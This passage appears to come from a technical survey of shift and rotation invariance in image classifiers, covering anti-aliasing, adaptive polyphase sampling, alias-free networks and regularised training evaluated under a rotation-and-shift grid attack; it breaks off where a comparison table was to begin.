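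The networks in these two studies need more computation than planar G-CNNs, because three-dimensional rotations require much larger feature maps. Gerken and colleagues' spherical network took 111 ms to process one image on a T4 graphics card, compared with 5.9 ms for a CNN with about as many weights. At the best batch size for each, the spherical network processed 14.6 images per second and the CNN 682. Yet the spherical classifier took 15 hours to train, while a CNN of equal accuracy took 26 because it needed many more rotated examples. Nowara and colleagues found no such saving. Their equivariant network, with half a million weights, took 90 minutes for each pass through the data, while the augmented CNN, with 111 million, took two hours.

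## Anti-aliased networks and one-pixel shifts

Cohen and Welling added rotation symmetry to the shift symmetry that ordinary convolution already has. In most CNNs, however, even the shift symmetry is lost after the first few layers. A typical network halves the width and height of its feature maps several times, because smaller maps need less computation and let later filters cover more of the image. This subsampling keeps every second value along each axis, and which values it keeps depends on where the image lies on the pixel grid.

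*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives an example with max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each group. Pooling the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 in pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1. A circular shift one place to the left moves the first value to the end, so the row becomes 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. Every pair now contains a 1, so pooling gives 1, 1, 1, 1, which isn't a shifted copy of the first result. The two averages also differ (0.5 and 1), so averaging over all positions at the end of the network does not restore invariance.

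A shift by two places would have been harmless, because it would only have moved the pooled row by one place. Each further halving of the resolution doubles the smallest safe shift. After five halvings, which is common in ImageNet networks, a shift is safe only if it is a multiple of 32 pixels along both axes, which is true of one in 1,024 whole-pixel shifts.

### Label changes after one pixel

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured how often a one-pixel shift changes a network's label. They used 1,000 random ImageNet images and pretrained networks from Keras and PyTorch. In one test, they cut a random square from the photograph, resized it to the network's usual input size, and moved the square by one pixel. In another, they shrank the photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black frame of 224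 pixels, and moved it by one pixel. The table gives the percentage of images whose label changed.

| Network | Cropped photograph | Small picture on black |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5 | 11 |
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2 | 18 |
| ResNet50 (Keras) | 14 | 29 |
| ResNet50 (PyTorch) | 6.1 | 20 |
| DenseNet121 (PyTorch) | 6.8 | 19 |

Azulay and Weiss applied the same small shift to every image, whereas the MIT group searched for a harmful one. The two versions of ResNet50 differ by more than a factor of two on cropped photographs, so the architecture can't be the only cause.

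Azulay and Weiss give two explanations. The first is based on the sampling theorem from signal processing, under which samples determine a signal completely only if the sampling rate is at least twice the signal's highest frequency. If a feature map varies slowly enough to meet this condition, the sum of the sampled values is the same wherever the grid falls. But if a filter responds only when an eye is exactly at its centre, a network that subsamples by two detects an eye on an even pixel and misses one on an odd pixel. To find where sensitivity to shifts builds up, they trained classifiers on the features of intermediate layers. A one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5% of the time for early layers, and more often for deeper ones.

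Their second explanation is that random crops seem to teach a network to ignore shifts only in pictures that resemble the training set. Nearly all of ImageNet's Tibetan terriers, for example, are centred close-ups of the dog's face. When the researchers placed pictures on the black frame, one-pixel changes altered roughly 10% of the more modern networks' labels for pictures of about 220 pixels and roughly 30% for pictures of about 100 pixels. Even with ordinary crops, the share of altered labels ranged from almost zero for the most typical photographs to nearly 30% for the least typical. The often-quoted figure of 30% therefore applies to unusual pictures, and 6% is closer for a normal ImageNet crop.

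### Blurring before subsampling

The textbook remedy for aliasing is to blur a signal before sampling it. Designers of CNNs had mostly given this up because max-pooling was more accurate than average-pooling, which blurs. Zhang showed that a network can have both, because max-pooling is really two operations. His version inserts a blur between them:

1. Take the maximum of each pair of neighbours at every position, without skipping any. The row from the example becomes 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1.
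2. Blur the result with the weights ¼, ½, ¼. This gives 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75.
3. Keep every second value: 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1.

The shifted row gives 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. The two outputs are now much closer, and both average 0.75. For convolutions that skip positions, the network similarly computes the convolution at every position, applies the activation function, then blurs and subsamples. The blur has fixed weights, so it adds no parameters to learn.

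Zhang measured consistency, the chance that a network gives the same label, right or wrong, to two randomly shifted crops of one photograph. The table shows ImageNet results, in per cent, without and with his five-value blur, which has weights in the ratio 1:4:6:4:1.

| Network | Natural accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.55 → 56.58 | 78.18 → 82.51 |
| VGG16 | 71.59 → 72.33 | 88.52 → 90.19 |
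| ResNet18 | 69.74 → 71.38 | 85.11 → 88.25 |
| ResNet50 | 76.16 → 77.04 | 89.20 → 91.31 |
| ResNet101 | 77.37 → 77.92 | 89.81 → 91.74 |
| DenseNet121 | 74.43 → 75.03 | 88.81 → 90.39 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.88 → 72.50 | 86.50 → 87.79 |

For ResNet50, the blur increased consistency by 2.1 points, while doubling the number of layers (ResNet101) added only 0.6. The gain in accuracy was surprising because blurring removes information. Zhang compared newly trained networks with downloaded ones, so differences between training runs could explain a little of the gain. But when one team later trained both versions of ResNet-18, it found a gain of two points, so the effect seems real.

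On CIFAR-10, blurring improved consistency more than augmentation did. A plain VGG network was 88.1% consistent when trained without shifted images and 96.6% when trained with them. Adding a seven-value blur raised these figures to 98.1% and 98.8%. In the network trained with shifts, the blur lowered accuracy on shifted images from 93.8% to 93.2%.

The blur also helped with small rotations. ImageNet-P consists of short clips in which a single picture gradually changes. In the rotation clips, ResNet50 changed its label between consecutive frames 6.79% of the time without the blur and 5.67% with the five-value blur. In the shift clips, the rate fell from 4.86% to 3.78%.

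Zhang reports timings only for VGG on CIFAR-10, where a batch of 100 images took 10.19 ms. Taking the maximum at every position added 3.0%, and the blur added another 5.5% to 9.3%, depending on its size. These percentages may not carry over to ResNets, which mostly shrink their feature maps with convolutions. Computing such a convolution at every position quadruples its arithmetic, so he left the first one in the ResNets, DenseNet and MobileNet unchanged.

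Removing all subsampling would solve the problem, but the later convolutions would need 4 to 256 times as much computation. Azulay and Weiss removed it from a small CIFAR-10 network, which became fully invariant to shifts and kept its accuracy of about 80%.

Even with blurring, ResNet50 assigns different labels to almost 9% of the pairs of crops. One reason is the activation function, most commonly ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If the next layer subtracts 0.75 from each value in the two blurred rows above and applies ReLU, the first row becomes 0, 0.25, 0, 0.25 and the second 0, 0, 0, 0, so their averages differ again. Azulay and Weiss use a similar example to argue that blurring before subsampling cannot guarantee invariance in a nonlinear network, even with an ideal filter. When they tested Zhang's networks on small pictures in a black frame, a one-pixel shift still changed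 about 15% of the labels.

### Letting the image choose the grid

Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, changed how the network chooses its subsampling grid, without removing the aliasing. Subsampling an image by two along each axis can use any of four grids, starting from an even or odd row and an even or odd column. A conventional network always uses the same one. After a one-pixel shift, the same four sets of values appear on different grids. Adaptive polyphase sampling (APS) computes the sum of squares for each set, across all channels, and keeps the set with the largest sum.

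In the pooling example, the dense maximum 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 splits into the sets 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 1, with sums of 2 and 4. APS keeps the second set because its sum is larger, whether or not the row has shifted. The outputs for the two images are therefore identical apart from a possible shift. ReLU preserves this match, and averaging at the end removes the shift, so the network gives the same answer for both images. This holds for any weights, trained or not. The only exceptions are ties between sets, which affected at most ten of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

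Chaman and Dokmanić trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet without shifted images and tested it with circular shifts of up to 32 pixels. Results are in per cent.

| Downsampling | Natural accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 64.88 | 80.39 |
| Five-value blur | 66.85 | 87.88 |
| APS | 67.05 | 100 |
| APS and five-value blur | 67.52 | 99.98 |

The blur still helps accuracy slightly, because APS doesn't remove the distortion that aliasing causes.

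Built-in invariance also holds on unfamiliar images. On upside-down CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet-18 trained with random shifts was 84.94% consistent and one with blurring was 89.21% consistent, while the APS network remained at 100%. But the APS network's accuracy was 44.79%, no better than the others', so most of its labels were wrong. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) gives an extreme example: a network that always outputs zero is perfectly shift-invariant but useless. The paper's method learns from the training data which grid to choose, instead of always choosing the one with the largest values.

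APS suits classification better than tasks that need a map as output. When the input shifts, the subsampled output also shifts, by a distance that depends on which grid APS picks. *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021) points out that this isn't equivariance in the usual sense, and adds a matching upsampling step.

### Shifts by a fraction of a pixel

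A moving camera rarely shifts the picture by a whole number of pixels. A half-pixel shift replaces every pixel value with one interpolated between the old ones, so the four grids no longer contain the same numbers and APS loses its guarantee. Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023) built a network that is also invariant to these shifts in *Alias-Free Convnets*. They treat the pixels as samples of a smooth underlying image, shift that image by any distance, and sample it again.

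For the guarantee to hold, no layer may create detail too fine for its grid. Filtering before each subsampling step takes care of the downsampling, but activation functions also create fine detail. Squaring a wave, for example, doubles its frequency:

cos²(ωt) = ½ + ½ cos(2ωt)

A polynomial of degree d multiplies the highest frequency by at most d, whereas ReLU's sharp corner creates frequencies without limit. The researchers therefore replaced the activation function with a quadratic, a₀ + a₁x + a₂x², with coefficients that the network learns for each channel. Each activation then works as follows:

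1. Resample the feature map on a finer grid.
2. Apply the quadratic to every value.
3. Remove the frequencies too high for the original grid, using a Fourier transform.
4. Return to the original grid.

For a quadratic, a grid 1.5 times as fine is enough. Some aliasing still occurs, but only at frequencies that the third step removes. The normalisation layers, which rescaled each pixel separately, also had to be changed to rescale a whole layer by one number.

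Three versions of ConvNeXt, a CNN from 2022, were compared on ImageNet. Grid accuracy here covers only circular shifts, either 961 in whole-pixel steps or 3,969 in half-pixel steps. The time per image comes from batches of 256, so it measures throughput rather than latency.

| | Conventional | APS | Alias-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural accuracy (%) | 82.12 | 82.11 | 81.04 |
| Consistency, whole-pixel shifts (%) | 94.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
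| Consistency, half-pixel shifts (%) | 92.0 | 93.2 | 100.0 |
| Grid accuracy, whole pixels (%) | 76.63 | 82.11 | 81.04 |
| Grid accuracy, half pixels (%) | 73.65 | 79.68 | 81.04 |
| Training time on eight A6000 GPUs (h) | 84 | 93 | 418 |
| Time per image on one A6000 (ms) | 1.39 | 1.56 | 9.16 |

On a third grid, with fractional shifts as small as a twelfth of a pixel, APS did worse than the conventional network (76.31% against 77.82%). The alias-free network stayed at 81.04%, as its guarantee requires.

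APS adds 11% to training time and 12% to inference time. The alias-free network takes five times as long to train as the conventional one and 6.6 times as long to run, and it loses 1.1 points of natural accuracy, mostly because of the new normalisation. Its 1.4-point advantage over APS on the half-pixel grid is small given the extra time and lost accuracy. Most of the extra time is spent resampling around each activation. Michaeli and colleagues expect faster code to narrow the gap, because merging similar steps into one GPU routine made an earlier image generator train about ten times faster.

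The guarantee matters more when images are degraded. As noise, blur and other corruptions became more severe, the conventional and APS networks lost a growing share of their accuracy to fractional shifts, up to 23%. The alias-free network lost no accuracy to these shifts, although the corruptions themselves still lowered it.

### Patches, position codes and attention

A vision transformer does most of its subsampling in one step. Cutting an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels is equivalent to a convolution that moves 16 pixels at a time, so a one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch. A circular shift of 16 pixels would only rearrange the patches, but the network also adds a position code, a learned vector that depends on the patch's place in the image. Later layers therefore receive different values for the same patch after it moves. Some transformers also restrict attention,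 the step in which patches exchange information, to small windows. In these models, a shift can put neighbouring patches into different windows.

Several fixes apply the idea behind APS to these steps. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) shifts the input so that the grid with the largest values lines up with the corners of the attention windows. *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (2023) similarly uses the image to choose the patch boundaries and windows, and also redesigns the position codes and patch merging. As in CNNs, choosing a grid does not solve the problem of fractional shifts.

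*Alias-Free ViT* follows the other route and removes the aliasing. It modifies XCiT, a transformer with some convolutional layers, which already forms its patches in several small convolutional steps instead of a single cut. The alias-free version filters out fine detail before each of these steps subsamples. It also drops the position codes, which Michaeli and Soudry found unnecessary in a network with convolutions between its attention layers. Attention itself needs more care. The standard version compares every pair of patches and turns the results into weights with a nonlinear function, the softmax, which can break equivariance to fractional shifts. XCiT's version compares channels instead. For two channels K_i and V_j, it needs only the sum over all positions n:

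Σ_n K_i(n) V_j(n)

When the image shifts circularly, both channels move together and the sum stays the same, even if the shift is a fraction of a pixel. The network can therefore apply a softmax to these sums without losing equivariance.

The table gives ImageNet results for circular shifts, in per cent.

| XCiT-Small | Natural accuracy | Consistency, half pixel | Grid accuracy, whole pixels | Grid accuracy, half pixels |
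|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 82.0 | 89.8 | 70.9 | 71.3 |
| APS | 81.3 | 94.0 | 81.3 | 78.2 |
| Alias-free | 81.8 | 99.4 | 81.3 | 81.1 |

The alias-free transformer's natural accuracy is only 0.2 points lower than the original's, and its accuracy on both grids is about ten points higher. A polynomial activation lowered accuracy too much, so Michaeli and Soudry kept the usual one and added only the resampling around it, which makes the network's invariance inexact. They acknowledge that the network needs more computation than the original.

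### Circular shifts and moving cameras

When a camera turns slightly, new scenery enters the picture at one edge and a strip disappears at the opposite edge. In a circular shift, the strip that disappears comes back on the other side. The guarantees of APS and the alias-free networks depend on this wraparound because they require that nothing enters or leaves the picture. No network can guarantee the same label for every real camera movement, since the object may leave the frame. Michaeli and colleagues name two cases in which circular shifts are realistic: an object on a uniform background, as in a photograph of the retina, and horizontal movement in a 360° panorama.

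The benefits are smaller with other shifts. Chaman and Dokmanić retested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ordinary black padding and shifted crops. The conventional network was 90.81% consistent, APS 95.12% and the five-value blur 95.13%, so choosing the grid was no better than blurring. Combining the two methods gave 96.25%. On ImageNet, Michaeli and colleagues moved the crop by up to ten pixels across a larger photograph. The alias-free ConvNeXt had the highest worst-case accuracy, but it led the conventional network by only 2.9 points and APS by 2.0.

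Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested one-pixel shifts that imitate a slight change in the camera's direction. About 11% of the time, such a shift could still fool networks designed to withstand circular shifts. It also significantly changed the internal representation of about 40% of the test images in large pretrained models such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2. That 40% can't be compared with the label changes in CNNs, because a representation can change while the label stays the same. But it suggests that training on huge collections of images has not made these models insensitive to small shifts. With Shifman and Weiss's own method, a one-pixel shift could fool such models on less than 5% of images, though accuracy fell by 1%.

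### Equivariance error in 410 networks

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, asked how much equivariance networks acquire through training, whatever their architecture. A test with whole-pixel shifts overlooks the aliasing from activation functions, so they measured the effect of an infinitesimally small movement instead. For a network or layer f, the Lie derivative is

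𝓛f(x) = d/dt [ T′₋ₜ f(Tₜx) ] at t = 0

where Tₜ moves the image by a distance t and T′₋ₜ moves the resulting features back. If f is equivariant, the movements cancel and the derivative is zero. Class scores have no position, so for a classifier's output the derivative is simply the rate at which the scores change as the image starts to move. If a score rises by 0.002 when the image moves by a hundredth of a pixel, the rate is about 0.2 per pixel. The researchers square these rates, average them over the outputs and the test images, and call the result the local equivariance error.

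A derivative follows the chain rule, which makes it possible to trace the error to individual layers. If h is followed by f, then

𝓛(f∘h)(x) = (𝓛f)(h(x)) + df · (𝓛h)(x)

The first term is the error that f introduces. The second is the error from h, which f may amplify or damp depending on its derivative df. On 100 ImageNet images, most of the error in CNNs came from downsampling and activation functions. In vision transformers, the largest single source was splitting the image into patches, and the rest was spread evenly over the other nonlinear layers, including attention and normalisation. In ResNet-50, each layer type's share of the error was almost the same for rotation and scaling as for shifts. Aliasing therefore seems to be the main cause of error for all three transformations, which is consistent with the steadier labels from Zhang's blurred network in the rotation clips.

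Across 410 pretrained classifiers, more accurate networks had a lower equivariance error for shifts, rotations and shearing. At equal accuracy, CNNs were no more equivariant than transformers. Larger models and larger training sets reduced the error more than Zhang's blur did in ResNet-50. A better training recipe also reduced it substantially. Much of that benefit came from blending training images or pasting parts of one into another, which has no obvious connection to equivariance.

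The measure covers only very small transformations of each image, so it can miss a failure a few pixels or degrees away. Gruver and colleagues found similar trends with shifts of up to ten pixels, but they measured average behaviour and did not search for the worst shift. All the networks were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and least equivariant on medical images of tissue and retinas. CNNs and transformers had similar gaps. These results agree with Azulay and Weiss's finding that learned invariance is weakest on unfamiliar images. The exact guarantees of APS and alias-free networks still hold on such images for circular shifts.

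Gruver and colleagues also fine-tuned a vision transformer, pretrained on photographs, on rotated MNIST. It reached 98.86% accuracy, compared with 97.72% for Cohen and Welling's G-CNN and 99.32% for the best steerable network. The comparison favours the transformer in one respect, since the equivariant networks were trained only on the rotated digits.

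## The ETH Zurich comparison of equivariant networks and regularised training

Yang and colleagues at ETH Zurich noted that most tests of rotation-equivariant networks had used random rotations. They instead tested these networks with the MIT group's grid attack, using rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to 3 pixels. They ran the same attack on ordinary networks trained with augmentation, worst-of-10 or an invariance penalty. The images came from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits cropped from street photographs. The ordinary networks were ResNet-32s, which are 32-layer CNNs, and each result is the mean of five training runs.

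### A penalty on changed outputs

Augmentation and worst-of-10 training ask for the right label on a transformed copy, but their loss never compares the copy with the original. Yang and colleagues add a term that does:

E [ ℓ(f(x), y) + λ R(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here x′ is the transformed copy, f(x) is the list of class scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities, and λ sets the weight of the penalty R. The first term can use the original image, the copy or both. For R they try two main choices. The squared distance compares the scores:

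‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities p of the original with the probabilities p′ of the copy, summed over the classes c:

Σ_c p′_c ln(p′_c / p_c)

Suppose a network has only two classes, cat and dog, and scores an upright cat 2 and 0, which gives "cat" a probability of 88%. A tilted copy scores 1 and 0, or 73%. The label is still right, but the squared distance between the scores is 1 and the KL divergence is 0.08, so training pulls the two outputs together before the label flips. If the copy scored 3 and 1, the probabilities would be the same as for the original, so the KL divergence would be zero, but the squared distance would be 2.

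A network can also bring either penalty to zero by giving every image the same output. In *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) point out that a large λ pushes training towards this useless solution. A very small λ has no effect, so choosing λ means trading natural accuracy against invariance.

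### Choosing the copy

The simplest choice for x′ is one random transformation, which turns the method into augmentation with a penalty. Worst-of-10 draws ten random transformations and keeps the one with either the highest classification loss or the highest penalty.

The remaining option starts from a random transformation and takes five gradient steps to increase the loss. Each step changes the shifts by 0.03 and the angle by 0.3. If these are pixels and degrees, which would match the MIT attack's steps of 1% of the range, five steps move the copy by at most 0.15 pixels and 1.5° from where it started. That is too little to reach a distant bad angle.

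### Results under the grid attack

The table gives accuracy in per cent, from the first version of the paper. "Augmented" means random rotations and shifts. "Originals" means that the classification loss included the untransformed images as well as their transformed copies.

| Network and training | CIFAR-10 natural | CIFAR-10 grid | SVHN natural | SVHN grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, standard | 92.11 | 9.52 | 95.48 | 18.85 |
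| ResNet-32, augmented | 89.93 | 58.29 | 93.97 | 82.60 |
| ResNet-32, augmented, KL penalty | 89.33 | 73.50 | 96.16 | 90.69 |
| ResNet-32, worst-of-10 | 91.76 | 71.17 | 96.03 | 90.35 |
| ResNet-32, worst-of-10 and originals | 93.44 | 68.14 | 96.56 | 88.83 |
| ResNet-32, worst-of-10, squared distance | 90.53 | 77.06 | 96.53 | 92.55 |
| ResNet-32, worst-of-10, KL penalty | 90.41 | 77.47 | 96.13 | 92.71 |
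| ResNet-32, gradient steps and originals, KL penalty | 89.98 | 78.93 | 96.14 | 92.42 |
| G-ResNet44, standard | 93.39 | 16.85 | 96.07 | 25.12 |
| G-ResNet44, augmented | 93.08 | 71.64 | 95.05 | 84.90 |
| Spatial transformer, standard | – | – | 95.61 | 36.68 |
| Spatial transformer, augmented | – | – | 95.55 | 79.28 |
| Equivariant transformer, standard | – | – | 95.53 | 13.15 |
| Equivariant transformer, augmented | – | – | 95.57 | 84.21 |

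The penalty helps most with plain augmentation, where it raises grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 15 points, to slightly above what worst-of-10 reaches without a penalty. In that run, the classification loss used only the upright originals, and only the penalty used the tilted copies. Using the tilted copies in the classification loss instead gave almost the same result (73.22%), so a network that has learned the label of the upright picture can apply it to the tilted one.

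Adding the KL penalty to worst-of-10 removed 22% of the remaining grid errors on CIFAR-10 and 24% on SVHN. On CIFAR-100, adding a squared-distance penalty and including the original images in the loss raised grid accuracy from 38.21% to 49.30%, while natural accuracy changed little, from 68.79% to 68.54%. This gain was larger in percentage points than those on the other two datasets, but it removed a smaller share of the errors, about 18%.

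Yang and colleagues chose λ using grid accuracy on the test set, which slightly inflates the accuracy reported for the penalised networks. The penalty helped over a wide range of λ, however, so this choice can't explain gains of 6 to 15 points, though it could explain the differences between penalties. On 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 77% has a sampling error of about 0.4 points, and the squared-distance and KL results with worst-of-10 differ by the same amount.

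They also repeated part of the test with the 7,500-point grid. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 70.35% to 68.28% for one worst-of-10 network and from 75.89% to 74.58% for a network with a penalty. The coarser grid therefore slightly understates the benefit of the penalty. They also plotted which angles caused errors for 100 random CIFAR-10 images. When the loss included the original images, these angles were more scattered without the penalty than with it.

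The MIT group's ±30° worst-of-10 network reached 77.33% on this grid only with a vote over ten copies of each picture. The penalised ResNet-32 reaches about the same accuracy with a single run per picture, but its natural accuracy is about three points lower than the voting network's.

### Why quarter turns don't help with small tilts

G-ResNet44 is Cohen and Welling's 44-layer residual network, built to be equivariant to the octic group. Dumont and colleagues had found it more robust than a plain ResNet-44 to small rotations and shifts by an average-case measure, though their CIFAR-10 figures look suspicious. Without rotation augmentation, it classifies 16.85% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the grid attack, which is better than 9.52% but still very low.

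This is because the octic group's quarter turns relate the output at one angle to the output 90° away. The 31 angles of the grid all lie between −30° and 30°, so no two are more than 60° apart, and the guarantee doesn't connect any of them. The group's reflections relate a dog tilted 10° to the left to the mirror image of that dog tilted 10° to the right, which doesn't constrain the network's answers for one dog at two angles. Even a network that satisfied the equivariance equation exactly could give a different label at every angle on the grid.

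Augmentation supplies the missing examples of small tilts, and the same network then reaches 71.64%, compared with 58.29% for the augmented ResNet-32. Shared filters may explain part of this lead, because the network learns about several angles from each tilted training image. But G-ResNet44 is also deeper and does more arithmetic per weight. The comparison doesn't include a plain ResNet-44 with the same augmentation, which would have separated these causes.

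From these figures, Yang and colleagues conclude that regularised training matches or outperforms specially designed networks. On SVHN, this holds for both natural accuracy and accuracy on the grid. On CIFAR-10, augmentation with the KL penalty is 1.9 points more accurate than G-ResNet44 on the grid, but its natural accuracy is 3.8 points lower. A user whose camera is only occasionally tilted might well prefer G-ResNet44, if the extra computation at inference is acceptable. The penalty adds no computation at inference to the trained ResNet-32.

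### Spatial transformers on house numbers

A spatial transformer is a small network placed before the classifier that estimates a rotation, shift or other warp and resamples the image accordingly. It is trained only on the classification loss, without angle labels. Without rotation augmentation, it had the highest accuracy of all the networks on the SVHN grid, at 36.68%, about twice that of the standard ResNet-32. With augmentation, it was less accurate than the augmented ResNet-32.

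The equivariant transformer first converts the image to coordinates in which a chosen transformation becomes a shift, as a rotation does in polar coordinates. It reached 13.15% without augmentation, below the standard network, and 84.21% with augmentation. Yang and colleagues left both designs out of the CIFAR-10 comparison because neither exceeded 86% natural accuracy there, even after an extensive search over learning rates.

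Because spatial transformers are hard to train as a single system, they also built a two-stage version with separately trained parts. One ResNet-32 learned from examples with known values to predict the rotation and shift of a transformed picture. Another, trained with augmentation, classified the corrected picture. They applied the correction in two ways. The "naive" way rotates the transformed picture back. The "trick" subtracts the predicted transformation from the true one and applies only the difference to the original picture. The table shows grid accuracy in per cent, by the kind of filling used to train the predictor.

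| Dataset | Trick, black | Trick, mirrored | Naive, black | Naive, mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.05 | 84.31 | 44.88 | 42.84 |
| SVHN | 90.95 | 90.28 | 64.91 | 59.68 |

The 84.31% is the highest CIFAR-10 grid accuracy in the paper, but a camera system couldn't reproduce it because doing so requires both the original picture and the true transformation. A system that had the original wouldn't need to correct anything. The naive method, which a real system could use, scored below plain augmentation on both datasets. The predictor evidently estimates the transformation well, since the remaining difference lowers accuracy only slightly. The second resampling, which adds blur and a second set of empty edges, lowers it by 26 to 41 points.

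### Training time and gradient steps

The penalty needs one more forward and backward pass per image, because the network has to process both the original and the copy. A count of passes, with each backward pass again counted as two forward ones, gives a rough idea of what each method costs:

| Training | Forward passes or their equivalent, per original image |
|---|---|
| Standard or augmented | 3 |
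| Augmented, with penalty | 6 |
| Worst-of-10 | 12 |
| Worst-of-10, with penalty | 15 |
| Five gradient steps, with penalty | 21 |
| Worst-of-20, with penalty | 25 |

By this count, adding the penalty doubles the computation for augmentation but increases it by only a quarter for worst-of-10. Augmentation with the penalty takes half as much computation as worst-of-10 without it and reaches slightly higher grid accuracy on both datasets. The count excludes the computation needed to transform the images.

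Yang and colleagues timed the methods on CIFAR-10, training each network on a single GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. At any fixed training time, they found higher grid accuracy with the penalty than without it. With the KL penalty, grid accuracy rose from 73.40% with one draw to 77.34% with ten, but only to 77.52% with twenty. They report that going from ten draws to twenty took about three times more training time, although the number of draws only doubled.

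All methods ran for 80,000 steps with 64 original images per step, or about 102 passes through CIFAR-10. The penalised networks also process a copy of each image, so the researchers trained the standard, augmented and worst-of-10 networks with 128 images per step as well and reported whichever result was higher. This prevents the penalised networks from having an advantage in the comparison because they process more images.

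Gradient steps are as weak an attack here as they were in the MIT experiments. A CIFAR-10 network trained with gradient steps and no penalty had a natural accuracy of 91.83%, which the gradient attack lowered to 89.87% and the grid search to 69.74%. Yet training with gradient steps and a KL penalty gave the highest accuracy under grid search of any deployable method in the table.

Searching for a high-loss transformation from one random starting point is a weak way to attack a particular image, because the search usually stops at a low local maximum of the loss. Training doesn't need to find the highest maximum each time. It starts from a new random point whenever an image reappears, so over 102 passes it covers the whole range of transformations and lowers the loss a little around every point it visits.

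That explains why a weak search can be useful in training, but not why it should beat worst-of-10. Without a penalty, gradient steps did worse than worst-of-10, reaching 69.74% against 71.17% on CIFAR-10 and 87.29% against 90.35% on SVHN. With a squared-distance penalty and the originals in the loss, they did better on CIFAR-100, with 52.58% against 49.30%. This advantage is surprising for adjustments of at most 1.5°, and the paper doesn't explain it. Perhaps worst-of-10 concentrates on the most extreme copies, while gradient steps leave the copies spread evenly over the range, so that the penalty ties the original to every part of it.

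### Two theorems about the best possible network

Yang and colleagues also prove two theorems about their transformation sets, each made up of the versions of one image that can occur in the data. Both theorems assume unlimited data, a function class that contains every invariant function, and training that finds the true minimum.

According to the first theorem, a network with the lowest possible worst-case loss gives the same output for every version in a set. Suppose a network assigns the correct label a probability of 90% for the upright picture and 60% for a tilted one. The worst-case loss depends on the 60%. Copying the upright output to the tilted picture lowers that loss, so the original network didn't have the lowest possible worst-case loss. The theorem also shows that minimising either the ordinary or the worst-case loss while holding the penalty at zero produces a network with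 the lowest worst-case loss.

The second theorem, on natural accuracy, assumes that the label depends only on which set an image belongs to, not on the particular version. For example, a house number is the same number at 0° and at 20°, so the best output for one version is also the best for the other. Under this assumption, the network with the lowest worst-case loss also has the lowest natural loss. If the data also contain every version in each set, the converse holds, and every network with the lowest natural loss must be invariant.

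SVHN satisfies the theorem's assumptions because house numbers appear at varying angles in street photographs. Consistent with the theorem, natural accuracy rose from 95.48% with standard training to 96.03% with worst-of-10 and 96.53% with the squared-distance penalty. But plain augmentation lowered it to 93.97%, so satisfying the assumptions isn't enough to protect natural accuracy in practice.

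### Why natural accuracy fell on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, natural accuracy fell from 92.11% to 91.76% with worst-of-10 and to 90.41% when the KL penalty was added. CIFAR-10 departs from the theorem's setting because its photographs are mostly upright, so strongly tilted versions aren't in the data and don't belong to the transformation sets. Training requires the network to handle them anyway, and the theorem doesn't cover this larger requirement. The assumption about labels is unlikely to explain the drop, because tilting a truck by 30° doesn't change its label.

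With unlimited data and network capacity, even the larger demand shouldn't reduce natural accuracy, since a tilted truck is never identical to a picture of a ship. The more likely causes are the 50,000 training images, the small network and the training itself. The row for worst-of-10 with originals supports this. Including upright pictures in the classification loss raised natural accuracy to 93.44%, above the standard network, while grid accuracy was still 68.14%. On CIFAR-100, the same change gave a natural accuracy of 73.03%, compared with 70.23% for standard training. Worst-of-10 training therefore needn't reduce accuracy on upright photographs, provided the network also trains on them.

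The penalty itself seems to reduce natural accuracy. When the loss included the original images, adding the squared-distance penalty on CIFAR-10 lowered natural accuracy from 93.44% to 91.13% and raised grid accuracy by almost eight points. Natural accuracy fell as λ increased, and choosing λ to maximise grid accuracy did not limit that drop.

Yang also worked on *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020). It shows theoretically that, in linear regression, adding perturbed examples with correct target values to the training data can increase the error on natural data, even when one predictor is perfect on both kinds of data.

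A small example shows how this can happen. Each picture has three features, a, b and c, and the true rule is y = a + 4c. Only tilted pictures have a nonzero c. The training set holds one upright picture with a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0, so y = 1. A learner that picks the smallest coefficients that fit this picture gets y = a, which is right for every upright picture. If the training set also includes a tilted picture with a = 0, b = 1, c = 1 and the correct value y = 4, the smallest coefficients that fit both pictures give y = a + 2b + 2c, which is wrong by 2b on upright pictures. The true rule is right for every picture, but two examples are too few to identify it.

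Raghunathan and colleagues' remedy is robust self-training, in which an ordinary model labels extra unlabelled images and the robust model learns from those labels too. They report that it improved both natural and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, for random as well as adversarial rotations. This is further evidence that the accuracy losses on CIFAR-10 come from too little data, and that robustness to rotation doesn't inherently conflict with accuracy on upright images.

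### The two versions of the paper

The table of results uses the version of June 2019. In the final NeurIPS text, many CIFAR-10 figures for worst-of-10 and the penalties changed slightly:

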